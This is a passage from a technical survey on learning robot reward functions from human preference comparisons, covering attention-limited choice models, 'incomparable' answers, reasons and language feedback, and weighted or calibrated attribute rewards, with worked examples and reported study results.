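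### Differences that people fail to notice

People may also miss the difference that matters. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models each answer as

$$\ln \frac{P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)}{P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)} = b + a\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores the person would give after studying both clips properly, $a$ is how much attention they give this pair, and $b$ is a habit unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever clip comes first. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

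Suppose the arm passes very close to someone's face on one of two trips, and the gap $\Delta$ between the trips is 3. With full attention ($a = 1$), people choose the better trip 95% of the time. If the camera angle hides how close the arm came and attention falls to 0.1, they choose it only 57% of the time. They would also choose the better trip 57% of the time with full attention if the gap were 0.3. Xing describes the pair with the larger gap as hard because the difference is hidden, and the pair with the smaller gap as hard because the trips are nearly equal. The answers depend only on the product $a\Delta$, so even unlimited answers can't separate the two cases.

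In this model, attention shrinks the whole gap between two clips, whichever attributes make it up. The model therefore doesn't describe a rater who watches the cup closely, and so judges care accurately, but ignores the distance to the person.

If attention is the same for every pair, all the gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but uneven attention can reverse it. Suppose trip A is better than trip B, and B is better than trip C, but the recording of A is dark. People choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but B wins 67.5% of its comparisons on average and A only 55%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore scores B above A and predicts that people will choose A over B only 41% of the time.

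Low attention also makes answers much less informative. The number of answers needed to tell which of two clips is better grows as $1/(a\Delta)^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many answers. Xing argues that choosing pairs more cleverly cannot make up for low attention. For a robot, adding a second camera or letting people replay the clips may be more useful.

The evidence comes from outside robotics. In votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies, Xing found more circular preferences than chance would produce, so no single score can represent the votes. These could come from uneven attention or, as in the earlier example with three raters, from voters who want different things. In a separate set of visual judgements, people differed sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the true difference. Their response times also gave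 information about the size of that difference that their choices did not.

### What "incomparable" adds

Christiano and colleagues discarded the answer when people declined to compare two clips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats such an answer as evidence that two attributes conflict. The rater sees two trajectories and, without naming any attribute, says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

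Drago and colleagues cite some evidence that people behave this way. In experiments by Tversky and Shafir, people postponed a decision more often when the options conflicted. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. But someone may also answer "incomparable" because the question is unclear or the recording is poor, and the model doesn't cover those cases.

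Suppose the rater judges $d$ attributes. Let $\delta_k$ be the first trajectory's lead over the second in attribute $k$, which is negative if the first is worse, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of these leads. Each answer gets a strength:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{first}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k, \\
h_{\text{equal}} &= \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma \sqrt{\sum_k (\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2} + \kappa.
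\end{aligned}
$$

The square root is large when the first trajectory is much better in one attribute and much worse in another. $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the rater is to such conflict, while $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ set how readily the rater answers "equal" or "incomparable". The probability of an answer is $e^h$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four. With one attribute and only the first two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

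For example, among the earlier trips with the cup, the hasty trip scored 9 for speed and 3 for care, the clean trip 5 and 9, and the slowest trip 4 and 7. The table uses $\alpha = 1$, $\kappa = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Answer | Hasty trip against clean trip | Clean trip against slowest trip |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.9% | 50.7% |
| Second is better | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Equal | 6.8% | 30.7% |
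| Incomparable | 85.5% | 16.1% |

The hasty trip leads by 4 in speed and trails by 6 in care, so the rater will probably call the pair incomparable. The clean trip is faster and more careful than the slowest one, so "first is better" is the most likely answer.

The formula measures how much the leads differ in size, even when they all favor the same trip. It can therefore make "incomparable" more likely than a clear preference when one trip is far better in one attribute and equal in the rest. A suitable $\gamma$ prevents this with two or three attributes, but with four or more, no value of $\gamma$ can prevent it and also meet the model's other requirements.

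### Why the loss is no longer convex

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a computer that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss cannot be convex in the score gaps when there are four possible answers and two or more attributes. The proof covers their own formula and any other that meets three basic requirements. The most likely answer must be that one trajectory is better when it is far better in every attribute, "equal" when the two match in every attribute, and "incomparable" when each is far better in some attribute.

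The two-attribute case shows why. Suppose the first trip leads in speed by $x$ and trails in care by $x$. At $x = 0$, the most likely answer must be "equal". At large positive and large negative values of $x$, it must be "incomparable". The proof assumes that the loss for each answer is convex along this line and reaches a contradiction:

1. "Incomparable" is the most likely of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 25% and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so this probability is the same everywhere.
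2. "Equal" is more likely than "incomparable" at $x = 0$, so the constant probability of "incomparable" must be below 50%.
3. If the probability of "equal" stayed above zero at either end, convexity would make it at least as high there as in the middle. But it has to be lower than that of "incomparable" at the ends and higher in the middle. It must therefore fall to zero at both ends.
4. At the ends, the two remaining answers then share more than 50% of the probability. Each must stay below "incomparable", which is itself below 50%, so neither can fall to zero. Their losses also level off and must be flat.
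5. With three constant probabilities, the fourth must be constant as well. "Equal" is zero at the ends, so it would be zero everywhere, although it has to be the most likely answer at $x = 0$.

Intuitively, "incomparable" may mean that the first trip is faster but less careful, or slower but more careful. Both explanations fit, so the loss has two minima separated by a region of higher loss, and training may settle in one that fits the other answers badly.

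More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Drago and colleagues' guarantee for such a solution includes an error term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more answers. For two attributes, they describe a method that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems. For three or more, the problem remains open.

### What the four answers can identify

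Even a perfect fit may leave the attributes uncertain. Drago and colleagues assume that each attribute score is a weighted sum of known features, that the engineer knows how many attributes there are, and that the comparisons are varied enough. Under their formula, the answers to those comparisons determine the sum of the attribute scores exactly, apart from the usual constant. How much the answers reveal about the individual attributes depends on how many attributes there are.

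With two attributes, the answers determine both scores except for which score belongs to which attribute and the scale of the conflict between them. The rater never mentions speed or care, so someone has to look at the scores and work out which is which. The scale can't be recovered because a larger conflict can cancel out a lower sensitivity. In the example, the hasty trip's leads were 4 and −6. Leads of 9 and −11 have the same sum but are twice as far from their average, so they give exactly the same four probabilities if $\gamma$ is halved.

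With three attributes, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. Suppose one trip scores 3 higher than another on speed, 3 lower on care and the same on distance from the person. The model would predict the same answers if the trip instead scored about 1.73 higher on both speed and care and about 3.46 lower on distance, because the differences would have the same sum, zero, and the same spread. The two sets of scores describe quite different trips. Any rotation of the scores that preserves their sum leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from the answers how far the scores have been rotated.

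Drago and colleagues illustrated this on a grid of 25 squares, with 5,000 answers from a simulated rater that followed their model exactly. With two goals, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, they recovered both scores closely. When they added a third goal, avoiding obstacles, the recovered scores for the other two wrongly included part of the penalty for being near an obstacle.

The uncertainty doesn't always affect the robot's behaviour. A policy that maximises the unweighted sum of the learned scores also maximises the true sum, whatever the number of attributes. With two attributes, any weighting of the learned scores leads to a policy that is best for some weighting of the true ones, although the most one-sided policies may be unreachable. With three, Pareto optimality is guaranteed only for weights that are close to equal.

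These limits apply when people never name an attribute. If people say which trip is faster, the speed score has to match those answers, and a score that mixes speed with care will make wrong predictions. The result is therefore a good reason to ask about attributes separately, and it doesn't show that named attribute scores are unreliable. However, we can't tell from separate answers about speed and care how much care is worth a given gain in speed. A speed score can also suffer from causal confusion if all the fast trips in the data happen to involve a red cup, because the score may then depend on the cup instead of the speed.

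The identification result also depends on Drago and colleagues' particular formula, unlike the convexity proof. They suspect that four answers limit how many attributes any model could recover, but they haven't proved it.

### Several rewards from ordinary choices

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, aim to infer several rewards from ordinary choices, where people cannot answer "incomparable". They assume that people add up several attributes with hidden weights and then choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under this assumption, they prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error, so halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

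However, their proof assumes that the difference between two trajectories in each attribute is known, and that only the weights need to be estimated. This is useful if a robot can already measure speed and spillage, but it doesn't provide a way to discover those attributes.

Ordinary choices by a person with fixed weights can't reveal the attribute scores by themselves, because different scores can give the same weighted total. If speed and care each have a weight of one half, a trip that scores 9 for speed and 3 for care totals 6, and so does one that scores 2 and 10. Two sets of attribute scores that give every trip the same total also predict the same choices. Myers and colleagues' method of learning several rewards from rankings instead uses answers from people or moods with different weights.

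### Using a stated reason to separate features

Another option is to ask people why they made their choice. In the example with the boxes, a person who heard "because it picks up the large box" would know the reason for the choice. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses such sentences to train a reward model.

A neural network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. A pretrained language model called T5 turns the task description into a list of the same length, $\theta$, and the stated reason into another, $\psi$. The overall score is the product $\phi(\tau)^\top \theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

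$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

The score splits in the same way, into a part that matches the reason, $\phi_{\parallel}(\tau)^\top\theta$, and a remainder, $\phi_{\perp}(\tau)^\top\theta$. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the matching part to predict the person's choice. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remainder. A looser version only encourages the trajectories to differ more in the matching part than in the remainder. A further term keeps the matching part from making up the whole score.

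For example, suppose the large red cube scores 2.6 points more than the small blue one, with 0.8 points from the direction of "the cube is larger" and 1.8 from the remainder, which represents colour. A standard reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 93%, so further training changes it little. But if the colours are swapped, the small red cube scores 1.0 point more than the large blue one. ReCouPLe uses only the 0.8 to predict the choice, which gives a probability of 69%, and penalises the 1.8. Training therefore increases the contribution from size and reduces the contribution from colour.

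The sentence "the cube is larger" doesn't by itself guarantee that its direction represents size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network that represents the trajectories could place colour in that direction and fit the data just as well. In the experiments, the reason stayed the same while the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so only size fits the shared direction in all of them. ReCouPLe therefore depends on the same reason appearing in tasks with different misleading features.

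The table gives the average accuracy on the four cube tasks after the colours were swapped. All the shared models trained on the four tasks together. The third row shows a simpler method that also trains the network to rank trajectories along the reason's direction but doesn't separate out the remainder.

| Reward model | Numerical measurements | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task, choices only | 80.6% | 32.3% |
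| Shared model, choices only | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Shared model, reasons as an extra training signal | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Strict ReCouPLe | 87.8% | 98.5% |

ReCouPLe helped a great deal with images but hardly at all with numerical measurements, where it beat the shared model without reasons by only 1.4 points. Much of the improvement with images came from training on tasks with different colours. Without the penalty on the remainder, accuracy on numerical measurements fell to 74.5%, well below the model that used no reasons.

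In the test with misleading backgrounds, people could have had several reasons for a choice, and the looser version did better. Its accuracy on the pushing task was 79%, compared with 37% for the shared model without reasons. Hwang and colleagues also tested the reward models on moving an object to a target, a task missing from the training data. Strict ReCouPLe was right about 66% of the pairs, and the shared model without reasons was right about 55%.

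People may not want to explain every choice. On the picking task with swapped colours, strict ReCouPLe was right 78% of the time when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, compared with 82% when all of them did. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy to 87%.

A program generated all of these reasons from the true reward, so they were always relevant, whereas people may give a reason that sounds good but didn't decide their choice. All the tests took place in simulation. ReCouPLe adds the two parts back together into one score for each trajectory. The reasons change which features that score depends on, but they don't give the user separate scores for speed and care.

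### Ticking reasons from a list

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons from real people, who compared pairs of simulated off-road drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. Each person chose the better drive and ticked one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

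A small neural network with two outputs then learned from 350 labelled pairs. One output gives a reward for each step and is trained in the usual way to match people's choices. The other predicts which reasons people ticked for the drive they chose. Both outputs use the same internal layer, so learning to predict "safe clearance" may help the network represent distance from obstacles.

Nayak and colleagues also tried regularisation, which penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between consecutive steps. The driving policy trained on a hand-written task reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often the policy reached the goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its drives in blind comparisons.

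| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot when there was no regularisation, but regularisation alone did better than reasons alone in all four columns. Adding reasons to regularisation raised success at one weight, lowered it at the other and left the annotators' preferences almost unchanged, though the drives kept slightly further from obstacles. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by stabilising a reward model trained on little data, which a simple penalty can do without extra work from the raters.

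Here too, the policy trains only on one overall score. The network also predicts the reasons, but these predictions can't serve as attribute scores, because people tick only the reasons that decided their choice. If two drives both keep well clear of the obstacles and one is shorter, a person will tick "shorter path" and leave "safe clearance" blank, so a blank doesn't mean the clearance was poor.

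### Telling the robot what to change

People can also comment on a single recording and ask for a change, such as "move farther from the stove". The comment names an attribute and the direction in which it should change. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) learned a reward from such comments in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

To teach a robot what comparative sentences mean, Yang and colleagues collected pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, whether or not the difference was an improvement. They trained one network to represent trajectories and fine-tuned the language model T5 to represent sentences, so that adding the sentence's representation to the first trajectory's gives roughly the second trajectory's. In two simulated environments, the sentence's representation pointed in the right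 direction for 85% and 83% of new examples.

After this preparation, the user watches one trajectory and types a request. The system adds the request to the trajectory's representation to produce an imaginary improved trajectory, then uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train the reward model to score it above the original. A person who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so distance from the stove probably matters more to them at that moment. The reward model therefore also learns to score the requested change above other possible changes. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

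Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person gave 20 requests in one session and made 20 ordinary comparisons in another. Half of them gave the requests first. After every five answers, they rated the recorded trajectory that the learned reward scored highest.

Survey ratings averaged 23.9% higher for the language method. Each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing, partly because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time the language method took, while only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. However, eight found comparisons convenient and only six said the same of typing. Ratings of the chosen trajectory fell between the fifth and tenth requests before recovering, which may be due to chance in such a small group.

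The study shows that naming an attribute can make each answer more useful, but the robot only selected from recorded trajectories and didn't train a new policy. The method can represent "faster" and "farther from the stove" as different requests, but the reward model again merges them into a single score for each user. Yang and colleagues also note that the system can handle requests only about objects that appeared in its earlier training data.

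## How do people's choices set the weights of attributes that are named in advance?

If a designer names the attributes and writes code to measure them, the robot only has to learn how much each one counts. Each overall choice makes some weights more likely and others less likely. There are only a few weights, so a few dozen choices can give a useful estimate. But the weights can't capture an attribute that the designer left out, so several groups have asked people more questions or let the robot learn extra attributes.

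### A weighted sum of attributes

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used this approach to learn how people want a car to drive. The overall score of a trajectory is a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_k w_k \Phi_k(\xi).$$

Here $\Phi_k(\xi)$ is the total amount of attribute $k$ over the trajectory $\xi$, and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight. The designer writes the function $\Phi_k$, and people's choices determine $w_k$.

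*Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* (Zhao, 2024), a lecture that covers this method, gives the example of a robot crossing a grid. The attributes are the number of snacks collected (weight 5), the distance from a puddle (2), the distance from the finish (−1) and the number of steps taken (−1). With these weights, one snack makes up for five extra steps.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, defined four attributes for the same driving problem that Sadigh and colleagues used: staying in lane, keeping to a target speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. The designer makes many decisions in these definitions before anyone answers a question. For example, the speed attribute is $-(v-1)^2$, where 1 is the target speed, so driving 10% too slowly gets the same penalty as driving 10% too fast, whatever the weight.

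### How one answer changes the weights

The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies the old probability of each set by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b_{\text{old}}(w)\, P(\text{answer} \mid w).$$

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of each answer comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

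Of the earlier trips with the cup, the hasty one scores 9 for speed and 3 for care, and the clean one scores 5 and 9. With weight $w$ on speed and $1 - w$ on care, the clean trip's total score minus the hasty trip's is $6 - 10w$. In this example, $w$ has only five possible values, each with a starting probability of 20%. The person chooses the clean trip. The robot then shows the clean trip next to a new one, which takes six seconds, spills 5 millilitres and scores 8 for speed and 7 for care. The person chooses the new trip.

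| Weight on speed | Chance of choosing clean over hasty | Belief after first answer | Chance of choosing new over clean | Belief after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 33% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 24% | 62% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 9% | 82% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 2% | 92% | 3% |

If the person never made mistakes, the first answer would rule out every weight above 0.6 and the second would rule out every weight below 0.4, leaving only 0.5. Because people do make mistakes, the robot lowers the probability of the other weights instead of ruling them out. With more attributes, each answer divides the space of possible weights with a plane and lowers the probability of the weights on one side.

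Listing every combination of weights is impractical when there are many attributes, so Katz and colleagues draw random samples from the belief. Sadigh and colleagues use a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak, so the belief can't split into separate peaks that explain the answers equally well. They also prove a limit on the number of rounds the method needs to converge.

### Choosing the next pair

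Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair that should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, adopted this measure and wrote the volume that an answer $a$ to a question $q$ removes as

$$V(q, a) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(a \mid w, q)\right].$$

The person's answer isn't known in advance, so the robot averages the volume removed over the possible answers. If the robot gives the first trip an average chance $p$ of winning, the expected volume removed is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. In the example, after the first answer, the new trip had a 42% chance of being chosen over the clean one, so the expected volume removed was 0.49. For repeating the first question, it was only 0.27, because the robot could already predict the answer with 84% probability.

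This version of the formula also gives two identical trips the highest possible value, 0.5, because each has a 50% chance of being chosen. But we would learn nothing from the answer. Expected information avoids this flaw, and Katz and colleagues note that later work got better results with it.

Sadigh and colleagues generate new trajectories instead of choosing from a library, but the most informative ones may still be unlike anything a person would want. Katz and colleagues show a pair chosen for its expected information in which a car repeatedly crashes into another in one clip, and leaves the road and drives backwards in the other. To get more realistic clips, they choose two likely sets of weights that clearly differ and show the best trajectory for each.

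### Driving in simulation

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories. They then tested it with people. According to Katz and colleagues, the learned rewards led to safe driving, but the best trajectories for different participants were almost indistinguishable.

The participants may have wanted the same thing, or the attributes may have been too coarse to show how they differed. Katz and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in their own study of 15 licensed drivers. With the four hand-written attributes, the best trajectories were again almost identical for all but one driver, who had chosen many clips of a car going backwards. The other drivers' trajectories varied more once the researchers added a learned attribute.

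The wording of the question can also affect the weights. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, gives the example "is ξ1 more safe or less safe than ξ2?" This asks about safety alone, but the method treats the answer as a choice between the trajectories as a whole. If someone took the question literally, the method would give safety too much weight.

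### When an attribute is missing

A missing attribute can shift the weights of the others in the wrong direction. Suppose a person wants the arm to keep away from their face, but the designer has named only speed and care. The person prefers the slowest trip, which scores 4 for speed and 7 for care, to the clean trip, which scores 5 and 9, because the slowest trip passes further from their face. The clean trip is better on both named attributes, so the robot treats the choice as a mistake. The probability of this mistake is 13% if the weight on speed is 0.1 and 25% if it is 0.9. If both weights were equally likely before the choice, 0.9 is now almost twice as likely as 0.1, so the robot favors speed more even though the person chose the slower trip.

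Sadigh accepts in the dissertation that designers may miss an attribute and that the true reward may not be a weighted sum. In either case, learning may never reach the true reward. Sadigh considers a self-driving car that predicts another driver's behaviour by assuming that the driver maximises a learned reward, and uses comparisons to estimate the error in that reward. For example, if the learned reward gives trajectory A a score of 3 and trajectory B a score of 5, but the person prefers A, the learned reward overrates B relative to A by more than 2.

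A learned reward can be accurate enough for one situation and dangerous in another. After 100 comparisons, Sadigh chose an error bound of 0.1 for the simulated car. That was small enough for a lane change, where the requirement to avoid a collision held for errors up to 0.11. At an intersection, the car could fail to meet this requirement with an error of only 0.025, and at 0.05 the cars collided.

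### Asking which attribute mattered

Basu and colleagues added a second question to each comparison: which attribute was most responsible for the person's preference? They assume that people usually name the attribute that contributes most to the difference in score. If two trajectories differ by $\Delta_k$ in attribute $k$, the chance that someone names attribute $f$ is

$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_k e^{\beta w_k |\Delta_k|}},$$

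where $\beta$ sets how reliably people identify it. The formula works properly only if the designer defines every attribute so that more of it is better. Otherwise, an attribute that the person strongly dislikes has a negative weight, and the formula predicts that they will rarely name it.

The second question helps most when one trip is better in every attribute. A person will probably prefer that trip whatever their weights, so the choice shows little about them. For example, the chance that a person prefers the clean trip to the slowest one is 87% if the weight on speed is 0.1 and 75% if it is 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that they name care as the reason is 85% at the first weight and 33% at the second, so the reason is much more informative than the choice.

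When two attributes conflict, asking for the reason behind a choice can add no information. Anyone who prefers the clean trip to the hasty one will presumably name care as the reason, since the clean trip is worse on speed. Basu and colleagues nevertheless treat the choice and the reason as independent given the weights. Here, the choice alone multiplies the odds of a speed weight of 0.3 rather than 0.7 by about 3.5. Counting the reason as well raises that factor to 12.5, so the robot becomes overconfident. Basu and colleagues describe independence as a design choice and mention an alternative in which the reason has to fit the person's choice.

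The tests used simulated driving with seven attributes, 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Adding the reasons gave better estimates of the weights and better driving, both with perfect simulated users and with users who made mistakes. In one test, estimates also improved when users could answer "I don't know" to the question about attributes. The estimates got much worse when the algorithm tried to predict these answers and chose its questions accordingly.

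A pilot study with a few real people also suggested that people choose between trajectories more reliably when they have to give a reason. According to the fitted values of $\beta$ for the choices, the chance of picking a trajectory that is better by 0.5 points rose from 69% to 94%. This may be because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few attributes and were therefore easier to compare.

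In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type. The researchers then showed them the best trajectory under each learned reward in ten new situations. The students chose the trajectory from the version with reasons 74% of the time. But each question in that version had two parts, so the students could give twice as many answers as in the version without reasons. The study shows that asking for reasons is useful, but not that it is a better use of people's time than asking for more comparisons.

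*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng et al., 2024) also asks for preferences about individual features. These answers can show whether a person wants more or less of a feature, as well as why they chose an option. If a person says that they prefer the lower speed in one of two trips, the weight on speed should be negative, at least for speeds in that range. Naming speed as the reason for a choice doesn't establish the sign of the weight when the chosen trip also differs in other ways.

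### Adding the missing attribute

More precise questions about the existing attributes can't supply one that the designer never wrote. Katz and colleagues let a small neural network learn an extra attribute from the comparisons themselves. The reward at each moment becomes

$$r(s) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(s) + w_{\text{nn}}\, \phi_{\text{nn}}(s),$$

where the functions $\phi_k$ are the four hand-written attributes and $\phi_{\text{nn}}$ is the output of the network. The network receives the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. Training adjusts the network and all the weights together so that the clips people chose score higher.

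Each of the 15 drivers compared 100 pairs for training and validation, then another 75 for testing. The extra attribute improved predictions on the test pairs for 14 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four hand-written attributes already predicted best. Adding more than one learned attribute made little difference.

The learned attribute is hard to name. For one driver, it rose when the car pointed along the road and fell when the car left the lanes or came close to the other car. It therefore overlaps with the hand-written attributes and corrects their definitions, as well as adding something new. A user couldn't sensibly ask for "more" of it the way they might ask for more care.

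The network can also learn only from the measurements it receives. At first, its inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind, so it gave both positions the same value. After the researchers added a measurement that distinguished them, the network learned that the driver preferred to be ahead. The hand-written collision attribute also gives both positions the same value, so no weight on it could have expressed this preference.

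The choice of training pairs also limits the method. Katz and colleagues chose the pairs to learn the weights of the four original attributes and trained the network afterwards, so the pairs might not include any that would reveal the missing attribute.

People can also teach the robot an attribute directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had people do this by physically guiding the robot. For example, a person might take hold of the arm and move it steadily away from someone's face. Each position along the path is farther from the face than the ones before it, so a single movement can rank many positions by distance, while an overall choice ranks only two trips.

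People can also describe the missing attribute in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to change the list of attributes. If a person sees a robot carrying coffee over a computer and types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as an attribute, widen it to distance from all electronics, and remove an irrelevant attribute such as distance from a wooden bowl. The language model also writes the code that measures each new attribute. The overall score is still a weighted sum, but the robot learns the weights from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

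The researchers tested FLEX on seven kinds of error in a simulated navigation task, scoring each result from 0 (the worst possible trajectory) to 1 (the best). When the list of attributes needed all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99, while a method that could only add attributes scored 0.69. Irrelevant attributes make it harder to learn the right weights, so adding everything that might matter isn't enough.

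Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX better than the two alternatives at understanding their intent. However, the researchers had told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The language model could often predict such preferences from common sense. According to the paper, this approach fails when a preference is personal or unusual.

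### When importance depends on the situation

Even with a complete list of attributes, a weighted sum can be too simple. As earlier examples showed, it can miss a balanced compromise between two attributes or a target that lies between two extremes. It also can't make the importance of one attribute depend on another.

Suppose someone doesn't mind how close the arm comes to a cold stove but wants it to stay away from a hot one. If the sum includes distance from the stove and temperature as separate attributes, moving the arm 40 centimetres further away adds the same amount to the score at every temperature. No single weight on distance can fit all of this person's choices, because the weight would have to be zero when the stove is cold and positive when it is hot.

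An engineer could add an attribute that multiplies distance by temperature, but would have to anticipate every such combination. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, which can represent combinations without a separate attribute for each one but needs enough answers to learn them.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the sum but adjust each attribute to the situation first. They argue that a hot stove doesn't change how much a person values safety over efficiency. It changes how much the distance from the stove matters for safety. A separate function for each attribute turns its original value $\phi_i(s)$ and the full state $s$ into a calibrated value:

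$$\phi'_i = g_i(\phi_i(s), s).$$

The weights then apply to the calibrated values. In this invented example, the calibrated distance from the stove has a weight of 0.6, and how direct the route is has a weight of 0.4.

| Stove | Route | Calibrated distance | Directness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cold | Detour | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Hot | Direct | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
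| Hot | Detour | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |

The robot takes the direct route when the stove is cold and the detour when it is hot, although the weights stay the same.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the calibration by showing a person two states and asking in which one the robot better respects a particular attribute. For distance from a laptop, one state might show an empty mug and the other a full mug dangerously close to the laptop. The person can also say that the two states are equal, as they might for any two distances from a cold stove. These answers train the calibration function through the Bradley-Terry loss. Overall comparisons then train the reward that combines the calibrated values.

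The experiments used a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three attributes, whose importance depended on two properties of the scene, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. The alternative methods learned from overall comparisons for one or more training rewards and had to infer the scene's effect on their own. The new method needed one-tenth as many overall comparisons to learn a new reward equally well. With five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate.

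The tenfold saving doesn't count the earlier questions used to learn the calibration. In the experiment where the situation affected only one attribute, every method first trained on 100 answers. The saving is therefore most useful when the robot has to learn many rewards from the same attributes, such as when several people share a kitchen. The simulated users' true rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated attributes, which is the form the method assumes.

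In a study with 12 people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that participants could teach the robot their own preferences and that these differed from person to person. These differences are a good reason to ask people about the effect of a hot stove or a full cup instead of programming one answer for everyone. The method still can't account for hidden context, such as whether the person is in a hurry.

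## How are attribute scores learned from separate comparisons?

A reward model can learn a separate score for each attribute from comparisons on that attribute, such as which of two trips is faster or which is more careful. Nobody has to write code to measure the attribute, which helps with qualities such as a soft step or a natural walk. Researchers developed the method mainly on simulated robots. In that work, a high score usually means the robot shows a lot of an attribute, which isn't always what a user wants.

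### One loss term for each attribute

Let $P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that a person will say recording $\sigma^1$ shows more of attribute $k$ than $\sigma^2$, based on the gap between their scores for that attribute. The loss adds up the usual terms over all pairs and over the attributes that people judged for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)} \sum_k \left[ \mu_{k,1} \ln P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_{k,2} \ln P_k(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right].$$

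As before, the two values of $\mu$ are 1 and 0 for a clear answer and one half each for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the hasty trip 1.5 for speed and 0 for care, and the clean trip 0.5 for speed and 2 for care. A person says the hasty trip is faster and the clean one is more careful. The predicted probability was 73% for the speed answer, which adds 0.31 to the loss, and 88% for the care answer, which adds 0.13. The total loss is 0.44.

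Each attribute's scores have their own zero point and scale, so a speed score of 3 isn't comparable to a care score of 3.

### Three designs for the reward model

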